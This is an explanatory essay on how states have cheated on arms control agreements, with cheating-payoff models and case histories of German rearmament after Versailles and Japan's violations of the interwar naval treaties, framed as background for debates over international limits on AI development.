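# Cheating on arms control agreements: the historical record, what cheaters gained, and what it implies for limits on AI

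## What counts as cheating and how its gains can be measured

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit weapons or military activities. Some agreements cap numbers, as the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did for battleships. Others ban a whole class of weapon or forbid testing it. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a founding text of the field by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, gave such agreements three aims: to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. Rivals can share these aims and still suspect each other of arming in secret.

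Researchers have proposed international limits on developing the most powerful AI systems, and a common objection is that some state would continue in secret. That objection can be tested against the history of arms control agreements, which states have secretly broken for about a century. Since 1945, that history is mostly nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other fields (the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe).

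### Violation, circumvention, withdrawal and breakout

A state commits a violation when it does something that an agreement in force forbids it to do. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, when it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 km from the nearest border and faced the wrong way (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*).

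Circumvention means gaining an advantage that an agreement was meant to prevent, without breaking the agreement's wording. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut Germany's forces to a fraction of their wartime size. But as Koch and colleagues read the treaty, it left Germany free to develop and produce arms abroad, and Germany did so.

A state can also leave an agreement openly. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many agreements allow withdrawal. The ABM Treaty let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces that clause to officials in the Nixon administration who wanted to keep the option of returning to missile defence. Withdrawing under such a clause does not violate the agreement. Hitler's repudiation of the Versailles arms limits in 1935 was just as open,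 but it was a violation because the treaty gave Germany no right to withdraw.

Breakout is a fast move, secret or open, from compliance to a forbidden capability. To guard against this, negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited uranium enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. Breakout can start from legal activity, since a civilian industry may already have most of what a weapons programme needs.

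Violations also differ in seriousness. A working paper from Deep Cuts, a German, Russian and American expert commission, notes that some are committed by field commanders who do not know the details of an agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the term "material breach" for violations that affect a treaty's object and purpose. But a material breach can have little military significance. That is the more pressing matter for a general staff, which needs to know whether a violation changes what a state could achieve in a war or a crisis.

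An accusation of violation is false if later evidence refutes it, and unproven if evidence never confirms or refutes it.

### Finding a violation and answering it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of this evidence comes from national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. These need no cooperation from the state being watched, and the ABM Treaty relied on them alone. Their legality was once disputed. A declassified history from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, quotes Soviet spokesmen who still called such satellites unlawful in 1960.

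Declarations are a state's own reports of what it holds and where. They are easy to falsify, but they commit a government to an account that others can check, and a false declaration is itself evidence of cheating. Much of the checking is done by inspectors, who can go indoors, where satellites cannot see, but who depend on the host government's cooperation. Koch and colleagues write that in Germany after 1919, the liaison officers assigned to help the Allied inspectors often blocked them. Inspectors also have to know where to go. A right to inspect would not have helped the United States find the Krasnoyarsk radar, though it could have helped to judge what was inside.

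In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection, What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article, which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, is still the standard statement of why detecting violations is not enough. Iklé argued that the political and military consequences of a discovered violation determine whether the violator gains in the end. A government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" has little to fear from even a very high chance of detection.

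*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, sorts the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations. He thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, because the injured country usually has other business with the violator that it does not want to spoil. If the worst that can happen to a cheater is a return to the starting point, the cheater can gain from cheating but cannot lose. Only punishment beyond restoration changes that, but the punisher must then spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

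Forty years later, Roberts found that the means of responding to violations had improved somewhat. Most treaties now had a standing body to hear complaints, and the UN Security Council had become a last resort. But agreements with many members had created a problem that Iklé did not foresee. A violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, which leaves the other members little reason to help with enforcement. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear work, as did East Asian states about Iraq's. The Deep Cuts paper calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

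### When cheating pays

Schelling and Halperin treated cheating as a strategic choice in which a government weighs what it could gain from violations it can hide against the risk and consequences of discovery. An agreement can therefore leave some violations undetected, as long as they are too small to be worth the risk. How small depends on the forces the agreement permits. Twenty hidden missiles add little when each side openly keeps a thousand, but a great deal when each side is supposed to have none. The argument relies on a premise from Schelling's (1960) essay in *Daedalus*, that arms control should strengthen each side's ability to retaliate and reduce what anyone could gain by striking first. If both sides could retaliate after a surprise attack, a modest secret stockpile gives a cheater very little advantage.

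The choice can be put as a comparison of expected values. Let *p* be the chance that the other side catches the cheater in time, *T* the payoff if it does not, *R* the payoff if it does, and *C* the payoff of complying. Cheating pays if

(1 − *p*)*T* + *pR* > *C*

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that undetected cheating yields *T* = 16, cheating that is detected in time yields *R* = 4, and compliance yields *C* = 10. If the chance of timely detection, *p*, is 0.3, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.4, which is more than compliance yields. If *p* is 0.7, the expected payoff falls to 7.6. The break-even point is (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*) = 6/12 = 0.5, and compliance has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above it. Changing one payoff at a time moves this threshold considerably.

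| Case | *T* | *R* | *C* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 4 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Larger prize for undetected cheating | 28 | 4 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Response only restores the balance | 16 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Response punishes harder | 16 | −2 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Compliance brings more benefit | 16 | 4 | 13 | 0.25 |

The third row is Iklé's coin toss, in which a caught cheater ends up no worse off than a complier, so only certain detection deters cheating. The Krasnoyarsk radar may be such a case, where better satellites would not have changed the decision to cheat. Koch and colleagues report that Soviet leaders assumed the United States would spot the construction early and expected Washington to dismiss it as a technicality.

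False accusations make complying a little less attractive. If a state that complies still runs a 10 per cent risk of being treated as a cheater, complying is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 rather than 10, and the break-even *p* in the starting case rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

The formula has limits. Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimate of *p*, which may be badly wrong. The formula also describes a single government making the calculation, but in Germany in the 1920s the army did much of the cheating, and it is unclear how much the early political leaders knew.

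### Detection in time

Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, set a standard of effective verification that spells out what "in time" requires. As quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the standard is that if the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect this soon enough to respond effectively and deny it the benefit. By this standard, an agreement can succeed even if a small breach goes unnoticed, but it fails if a large breach comes to light only after the cheater has benefited, however good the evidence.

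American officials had earlier spoken of "adequate" verification, and critics took the change to "effective" as a stricter standard. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass argued that the real dispute was about military doctrine. Those satisfied with "adequate" verification believed that marginal changes between two huge arsenals hardly mattered, while those who demanded "effective" verification thought a marginal lead was worth having. Krass's own standard, the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response, is close to Nitze's wording. People could accept that standard and still disagree about which violations were militarily significant.

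Detection time runs from the start of a violation to the moment when another state holds convincing evidence of it. That state must then persuade its allies, find the money and build something, or apply some other pressure that works. The cheater's head start is the sum of the two:

head start = detection time + response time

If a state secretly builds ten missiles a month, and its rival takes 12 months to get proof and another 18 to match the production, the cheater's head start is 30 months, or 300 missiles. Halving the detection time to six months reduces that lead by only a fifth, to 24 months and 240 missiles. If the hidden force becomes militarily significant at 200 missiles, it reaches that point in month 20. Proof in month 12 then leaves a response window (the time in which the other side can still act to cancel the gain) of eight months, which is too short for a response that takes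 18. The rival would need proof by month two to act in time. Preparing the response in advance could therefore help more than adding another satellite to speed up detection.

Open withdrawal reduces the first term to almost nothing, because the departing state announces that it is leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the ABM Treaty required six. Notice helps less if the state has already done much of the work in secret.

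### The opposing starting positions

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, gave the pessimists their best-known argument in *House of Cards* (1992). He wrote that arms control agreements worthy of the name are "achievable only between states who do not need them", because the hostility that makes limits desirable also makes rivals unwilling to accept limits that constrain them, or to keep to them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, has restated the case and complains that the United States is so keen to protect the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Koch and colleagues, writing for the same institute, offer some support. The prospect of a response did not prevent the violation in any of their four cases, and only one violation ended peacefully. They admit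 that their sample is skewed because all four are cases of cheating.

Gray's claim is hard to test, because whenever an agreement holds, one can say that its parties did not really need it. The claim also treats rivalry as fixed. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that leadership changes and domestic unrest create uncertainty between adversaries, which can make agreements possible.

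*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements are scarce because inspections that detect cheating can also expose a state's military weaknesses. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, according to the paper, since a state that wants to prove its good faith can allow inspections. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it has learned, and sometimes no level of openness does both. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while battleship limits proved feasible because spies could check them. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor from outside.

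Their model gives the cheater's choice a fuller form. If the arming state stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

The right side measures the temptation to cheat, where *k* is the cost of a round of secret arming, λ is the chance that it succeeds, *W* is what the newly armed state could expect from a conflict, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is a discount on future payoffs. The left side is *S*, the surplus from avoiding an arms race or war, weighted by the chance that the cheater loses its share, either because the weapon appears or because intelligence catches the attempt first (probability τ). With invented values of δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *W* − *V* = 50, the deal holds only if the surplus is at least about 14 when τ is 0.2, or about 6 when τ is 0.6. Inspections raise τ, but they also expose the state that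 admits them.

The same inequality gives some support to a third view, that imperfect detection is enough to deter cheating. Even at τ = 0.2, a deal survives if both sides value it enough. Governments have sometimes acted on a similar view. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, American officials knew in the early 1970s that a total ban on missile defences would be easier to verify than a treaty that allowed some testing. Several still preferred to allow testing, and accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating, because they wanted the United States to keep testing. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that fear of discovery restrained Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s, but only in part.

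The optimists' case depends on *R* staying low, which requires governments to punish violations, and Gray's followers doubt they will. It also depends on *T* staying moderate. If a secret programme could give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they can respond, *T* might be 100 rather than 16. The break-even chance of timely detection would then be 0.94, which few monitoring systems could achieve. War on the Rocks has published an analysis of what others would have to observe under a possible AI agreement, what else a state would disclose in showing it, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

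## Germany's secret rearmament, 1919 to 1939

The Treaty of Versailles gave inspectors more access than almost any agreement since, but Germany violated it from the start. Until 1933, under the democratic Weimar Republic, the violations were small and scattered, and the army and navy ran most of them. Hitler then rearmed on a far larger scale, in secret for two years and openly from March 1935. Historians disagree about how much the earlier secret work contributed to the army that went to war in 1939.

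### The limits and the inspectors

The treaty capped the German army at 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. It abolished conscription and required soldiers to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that the army could not build up a reserve by passing men through quickly. It also abolished the Great General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. Germany could not have tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, military aircraft or submarines. The navy could keep 15,000 men, six battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats, and no new armoured ship could exceed 10,000 tons. Germany had no part in negotiating these terms. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses*, it accepted them under threat of an Allied invasion and with the sea blockade still in place.

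Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament and could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. They carried out 33,381 inspections with about 400 officers and 1,000 supporting staff, according to Fred Tanner's chapter in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 1992). Germany paid all the costs. By the spring of 1922 it had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to press figures that Tanner quotes.

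The inspectors never had a reliable starting count because the treaty came into force late, after the German army had demobilised and disposed of weapons with no Allied officer watching. Nobody could check what the army claimed to have destroyed. To make up for poor cooperation, the inspectors paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden material they helped to find. At one plant in Saxony, 600 gun barrels were hidden.

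In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany then refused to admit inspection teams that included French or Belgian officers, and inspections almost stopped until September 1924. The general inspection that followed made more than 2,000 site visits and found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. That figure understates the military importance of the failures, which included a rebuilt general staff and the training of short-term recruits. The Allies thought them serious enough to stay in the Cologne area for about a year after they were due to leave.

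### How the army and navy evaded the limits

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, kept the general staff alive under the name Truppenamt, or Troop Office. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, describes its sections for operations, organisation, statistics and training. The office also housed a hidden air staff, which grew from three men to 15, and a group that handled secret dealings with the Soviet army. The inspectors had uncovered the disguised staff by 1924. The treaty forbade Germany to re-create the old staff in any form, although the historian Harold Gordon, whom Burns and Urquidi cite, argued that the Truppenamt was legal and that any army needed such an office.

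Seeckt looked to the Soviet Union for a place to work on forbidden weapons, since it was as hostile to the postwar settlement as Germany was. The two countries normalised relations at Rapallo in April 1922. Seeckt at first hoped to move banned arms production to the Soviet Union, but most of the production ventures failed because of the country's difficult economy, as the historian Ian Johnson recounts in *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks. Training schools and test sites were more successful.

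The most important site was an airfield at Lipetsk, about 500 km southeast of Moscow, which the Soviet air force handed over to the Germans in 1925. Johnson estimates that nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there before it closed in 1933. The number of trained aircrew was much smaller. Burns and Urquidi give about 120 fighter pilots up to 1933 and nearly 100 observers up to 1930. German manufacturers also sent their prototypes to Lipetsk for testing.

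A tank school at Kazan, which the Germans called Kama, served the same purpose for armoured warfare. Engineers from Krupp, Daimler and MAN tested designs there that their firms disguised as tractors at home. Heinz Guderian, later Germany's best-known tank commander, spent time at the school. The German and Soviet armies also experimented with poison gas at other sites, but the Germans concluded that gas did not suit the mobile warfare they were planning.

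The German navy preserved its knowledge of submarines through a Dutch front company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), which Krupp set up in 1922 and staffed with its own naval designers from Kiel. The navy subsidised the work. Foreign navies bought the designs, and some let German crews run the sea trials. A 250-ton boat built in Finland became the prototype for the later U-1 to U-24, and a 750-ton boat built at Cadiz in Spain became the model for U-25 and U-26.

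Burns and Urquidi see IvS as circumvention, and they are probably right because it worked abroad, even though the navy subsidized it. Lipetsk is harder to describe that way, because the treaty forbade Germans to go abroad for military training.

Some of the navy's money came from secret funds run by Captain Walter Lohmann, the head of its transport department. Lohmann financed submarine work and naval aviation, but he also bought into ordinary businesses, including the film company Phoebus. When Phoebus ran into financial trouble in 1927, the *Berliner Tageblatt* newspaper revealed where the company's money had come from. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, lost his post over the affair in January 1928. The government responded by supervising the secret programmes more closely, but it did not end them.

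Seeckt wrote in 1922 that the government must not even know officially about the Soviet work, but in practice the secret was kept less strictly. Gustav Stresemann was chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister until 1929. Koch and colleagues cite strong evidence from Hans Gatzke's 1954 book about him that he knew of many of the evasions and approved of them.

### What Britain and France knew

Germany's secret military dealings with the Soviet Union became public in December 1926. The aircraft maker Junkers had lost a lot of money on a factory near Moscow, and its owner leaked details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* reported secret shipments of munitions from Russia to Germany. Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, then described the army's evasions at length in the Reichstag, and the government lost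 a vote of no confidence.

The Allies did nothing in response, and according to Gatzke, Scheidemann had told them little they did not already know apart from the Russian connection. On 12 December, nine days after the newspaper report, they agreed to withdraw the military control commission, which left on 31 January 1927. Its final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, stated that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allied military committee above the commission, nevertheless announced that Germany had fully complied. TIME's *Momentous Transition* said at the time that this was untrue and that Foch knew it. In the magazine's view, the Allies had decided that Germany was disarmed enough for France to be safe.

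The Allies also had diplomatic reasons to let the matter drop. In the Locarno Pact of 1925 Germany promised to respect the demilitarised Rhineland, and Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, later claimed that the Allies ended the inspections in exchange for the pact. Britain and France had disagreed about enforcement from the beginning. France wanted to punish violations by occupying territory, while Britain suspected that France was using disarmament as a pretext to cripple Germany. Joint threats could work, however. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, which sped up disarmament so much that Germany had met most of the terms by the autumn. The Allies' divergent priorities and the effect of united policies backed by sanctions are two of the main themes of Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I*.

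After 1927 the Allies relied on attachés, spies and open sources. Foch's staff combed German newspapers and manufacturers' catalogues for signs of illegal work. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of violation. Part of his evidence for a revived general staff was a section headed "Generalstab" in the defence ministry's telephone directory. Two years later the British attaché in Berlin reported that German units trained with anti-tank guns that had wooden barrels but real carriages. With a hidden stock of steel barrels, the guns could have been made usable within hours. Yet both men judged that the German army was not a danger at the time, though they expected that it might become one.

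Burns and Urquidi conclude from such reports that ordinary intelligence was about as effective as the inspectors had been. They also find no evidence that Germany increased its violations once the inspectors had gone. Koch and colleagues, however, write that after the inspectors left, research and development sped up and production of banned arms began to accelerate.

Inspectors could still produce evidence for use in public, which spies could not. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament, and the British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, refused to help bring the case before the League of Nations. He first argued that it might disrupt the disarmament talks in Geneva, and later added that Britain's information came from secret sources and would not serve as proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that a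 French appeal to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the plan.

### The navy under Hitler

Hitler's government included two large battleships, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, in its 1934 budget. By then German workers had smuggled parts for 12 submarines into the naval base at Kiel, and early in 1935 Hitler gave permission to assemble them. Both decisions violated the Versailles treaty, but Britain then made them legal.

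The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 allowed Germany to build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Szudarek (2017), in *Brytyjsko-niemiecki układ morski z 18 czerwca 1935 roku*, calculates that this raised the ceiling on the German fleet from 108,000 to 420,500 tons. Five months earlier, the Admiralty was considering a limit of 178,000 tons. The submarine limit was higher, at 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, and Germany could claim equality if it judged that circumstances required it.

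British ministers did not want to impose sanctions, and they saw Hitler's offer as the only alternative to a German fleet with no limit at all. An election was approaching, and they thought voters would not forgive a refusal. The Admiralty also worried about Japan, and the Foreign Office hoped the deal would lead to a wider settlement, including a pact on air forces. The deal came only two months after Britain, France and Italy had jointly promised to oppose further German changes to the treaty. Maiolo argues in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval diplomacy with Germany was far more rational than earlier historians suggested. They often treated its part in the deal as plain appeasement.

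Germany later understated the size of its biggest ships. The figures below are for standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel.

| Class | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland* (three ships) | 10,000 | about 10,600 to 12,300 | 6 to 23% |
| *Scharnhorst* (two ships) | 26,000 | about 31,000 | 19% |
| *Bismarck* (name ship) | 35,000 | about 41,700 | 19% |

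The legal position differed from class to class. The *Deutschland* ships, which foreigners called pocket battleships, exceeded the Versailles limit of 10,000 tons, even though welded hulls and diesel engines saved considerable weight. Germany declared a false size for *Scharnhorst*, but her real size was still below the 35,000-ton limit for battleships that the main naval powers had agreed. Germany accepted that limit in 1937, and *Bismarck* was well over it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Britain did not protest over *Bismarck* and her sister *Tirpitz* because it believed Germany did not intend them for the open ocean. The extra tonnage improved the ships' protection but brought little strategic advantage. The Royal Navy sank *Bismarck* in May 1941, on her first Atlantic operation.

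Submarines mattered far more. Germany commissioned U-1 on 29 June 1935, 11 days after the agreement. It could not have done so that quickly without the years of secret design work and the parts at Kiel. But the force grew slowly. When war began in September 1939, Germany had 57 U-boats, 46 of them ready for operations. More than half of the 57 were small coastal boats of the kind IvS had tried out in Finland.

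### How much the secret work mattered

Johnson goes furthest in arguing that the secret work was decisive. In the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork*, an article about his 2021 book *Faustian Bargain*, he argues that Germany could not have started a war without it. He says almost every tank Germany had in 1939 drew on engineering done in the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues make the milder claim that no single Weimar violation had a dramatic military effect, but that together the violations gave Hitler a foundation to build on.

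Burns and Urquidi, however, conclude that the evasions of 1920 to 1932 did not significantly increase Germany's military capacity. Germany gained more from what the treaty allowed, such as careful recruitment and good training. The figures in this table support their conclusion. Most of the earlier figures come from their study, and the army total for 1939 comes from the University of Notre Dame.

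| | Versailles limit | 1931–32 | Late 1934 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army (men) | 100,000 | about 100,000 | 240,000 to 290,000 | nearly 4 million |
| Military aircraft | 0 | 70 (1931) | 276 (British estimate for 1934) | thousands |
| Tanks | 0 | 10 (1931) | more than 100 | thousands |
| Submarines | 0 | 0 | parts for 12 | 57 |

Supplies were just as limited. In February 1927, weeks after the inspectors had left, the army's commander told the cabinet that its illegal stocks included 350,000 rifles and 675 guns, but that it had ammunition for only one day of battle. In March 1933 the army still had enough for just 14 days of war with Poland. Even if Germany had called up everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer men than the active French army, according to UNIDIR. In 1929 France kept more than 350,000 soldiers in Europe, and Poland kept more than 250,000.

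Hitler's first expansion of the army is a fair test of how much the earlier secret preparations had achieved. Late in 1933 he ordered the army to triple to 21 divisions and 300,000 men. Army planners had been working towards that size since 1925, but reaching it still took about 18 months because weapons and equipment were short. Aircraft production grew from about 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936, by which time Germany was rearming openly.

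Johnson's point is mainly about quality and time, which a count of men and tanks does not capture. An air force needs instructors and experienced designers before it can grow, and Germany had some of both in 1935. But his claim that Germany would otherwise have had no modern aircraft goes too far. The Messerschmitt 109 fighter and the Junkers 87 dive bomber, two of its main aircraft in 1939, first flew in 1935, two years after Lipetsk closed. The secret period probably saved Germany a few years of preparation, but it did not give Germany an army that could defeat its neighbours. Those neighbours also had time to act on what they knew, since more than nine years passed between the *Manchester Guardian*'s report and the German march into the Rhineland in March 1936.

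Hitler seems to have understood that he was vulnerable. Until Germany recovered the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border, in March 1935, he feared that a flagrant violation would give France a reason to occupy the region. After that he stopped hiding German rearmament and began to exaggerate it. French estimates of German strength were already too high because they counted part-time Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, when its army had fewer than 220,000. The French therefore did not realise how superior their forces were when the Rhineland crisis came, and they would not act without Britain. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that French or British military action would have succeeded quickly, most likely by forcing a hasty German retreat.

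## Japan and the naval treaties, 1922 to 1941

Japan helped negotiate its naval limits and signed them freely, and no inspectors checked its compliance. It secretly exceeded the limits, mainly by building cruisers heavier than it declared. But most of its navy's strength when it went to war in December 1941 came from ships and weapons the treaties allowed, or from building after the treaties lapsed.

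### The limits and the missing inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 halted a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) between the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy also signed. The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set total tonnages for the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Aircraft carriers were limited to 27,000 tons, though each country could build two of up to 33,000. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, with no limit on their number.

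The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed that gap for the three largest navies. It defined heavy cruisers as those with guns above 6.1 inches and allowed Japan 12, the United States 18 and Britain 15 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Permitted tonnage | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
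| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's admirals wanted 70 per cent of American strength, which they thought they needed to win in home waters. Japan accepted 60 per cent in capital ships, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, John Maurer concludes that this bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

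Many Japanese officers saw only the inferior ratio. Kato Kanji, a senior officer, shouted in tears that war with America had begun that day, as Costlow (2022) recounts in *Five Arms Control Lessons*. By 1930 Kato headed the naval general staff, and he tried to persuade the emperor to block the London Treaty (National Diet Library, *London Naval Conference*).

Neither treaty provided for inspection. Governments reported the size of their own ships, at first only for capital ships and carriers. The British prime minister confirmed in 1924 that no signatory had to tell the others anything about a new cruiser (Hansard, 1924). The London Treaty extended reporting to most smaller warships, within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. Foreign attachés could count Japan's cruisers but had no way to check their displacement.

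### Cruisers heavier than declared

In July 1922 the Japanese navy denied that it was evading the Washington Treaty by building more small warships. Its statement, printed in a New Zealand newspaper (*Japan's Navy*, Papers Past), announced four cruisers of 10,000 tons each. These became the Myoko class, which broke the treaty.

The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had kept to the limit partly by leaving out torpedoes. Weapons and Warfare recounts that the naval staff put them back after another officer took over the design, and also added guns and living quarters. The staff calculated that the changes would add 500 metric tons and knew this would break the limit. On trials the first ship, *Nachi*, was almost 1,500 metric tons over the original design, so the staff had planned about a third of the excess. The rest probably came from poor weight control. The ship floated nearly four feet too deep,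 which left only six feet of its side armour above the water amidships.

| Class (four ships each) | Declared (tons) | Actual when new (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myoko* (completed 1928–29) | 10,000 | about 11,250 to 11,630 | 12 to 16% |
| *Takao* (completed 1932) | about 10,000 | about 11,350 | about 14% |
| *Mogami* (completed 1935–37) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 29% |

Some accounts put the Myoko class's displacement as high as 13,000 tons. That figure is close to *Nachi*'s weight on trials, which included fuel that the treaty's definition of displacement left out.

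The *Mogami* figures were the least believable. The London Treaty left Japan no room for more heavy cruisers and little for light ones, so the navy declared an 8,500-ton light cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a speed of 37 knots. Britain's chief naval constructor reportedly said that the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard. He was right to be suspicious, but Britain could not have proved the figures false without access to the ships.

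The 12 cruisers together weighed about 20,000 tons more than Japan declared. The excess was the weight of two cruisers, about a tenth of Japan's cruiser allowance and less than 3 per cent of its total warship allowance.

### Ships built for later conversion

Japan also prepared for the end of the limits without breaking them. The navy designed the *Mogami* class so that it could later replace the triple 6.1-inch turrets with twin 8-inch ones, and it began doing so in 1939. It also gave 8-inch guns to the two *Tone*-class ships, which it had planned as further *Mogamis*. These changes took Japan from the permitted 12 heavy cruisers to 18, as many as the United States had in December 1941. They circumvented the London Treaty, which limited the guns a cruiser carried but not the guns it might carry later.

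The Washington Treaty had tried to prevent one form of such preparation by forbidding signatories to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. But the ban did not cover naval support ships, and in the 1930s Japan built submarine tenders that it could later turn into carriers. The London Treaty exempted support ships from its limits only if they met several conditions, including a design speed of no more than 20 knots and no equipment for landing aircraft, so Japan had to leave the flight decks until later.

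Two large liners that became the carriers *Hiyo* and *Junyo* raised no such legal problem, because Japan laid them down in 1939. The conversions were also slow to produce carriers. When war began, only two of these ships were in service as carriers, the former tender *Zuiho* and the small *Kasuga Maru*, which the navy had taken over as an unfinished liner.

### The price of overloaded hulls

The London Treaty did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan used the exemption to build torpedo boats that could do the work of destroyers, with three 12.7-cm guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. The first, *Chidori*, rolled more than 30 degrees in a turn during its trials, and the shipyard added bulges to its sides. Its sister ship *Tomozuru* capsized in rough weather near Sasebo on 12 March 1934, 16 days after completion, and 100 men died. The engineer Hideo Kobayashi, in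 *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, attributes the loss to heavy weapons that raised the centre of gravity too far. The navy then reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and modified ships throughout 1934 and 1935.

In September 1935 a typhoon hit the Fourth Fleet on exercises off northern Japan. Waves tore the bows off two destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged every other ship to some degree. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* reports that two months earlier an officer who had examined wrinkled plating on a sister ship warned that the class was seriously weak and that the navy should reconsider sending it on the exercise. His superior rejected the advice because he feared embarrassment.

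The navy concealed the damage. News of *Tomozuru*, by contrast, had reached New Zealand newspapers within days, as Papers Past shows. Workers stripped the plates and decks from most of the smaller ships to reinforce them, and went back from welding to riveting in critical places. They did not finish until the end of 1938.

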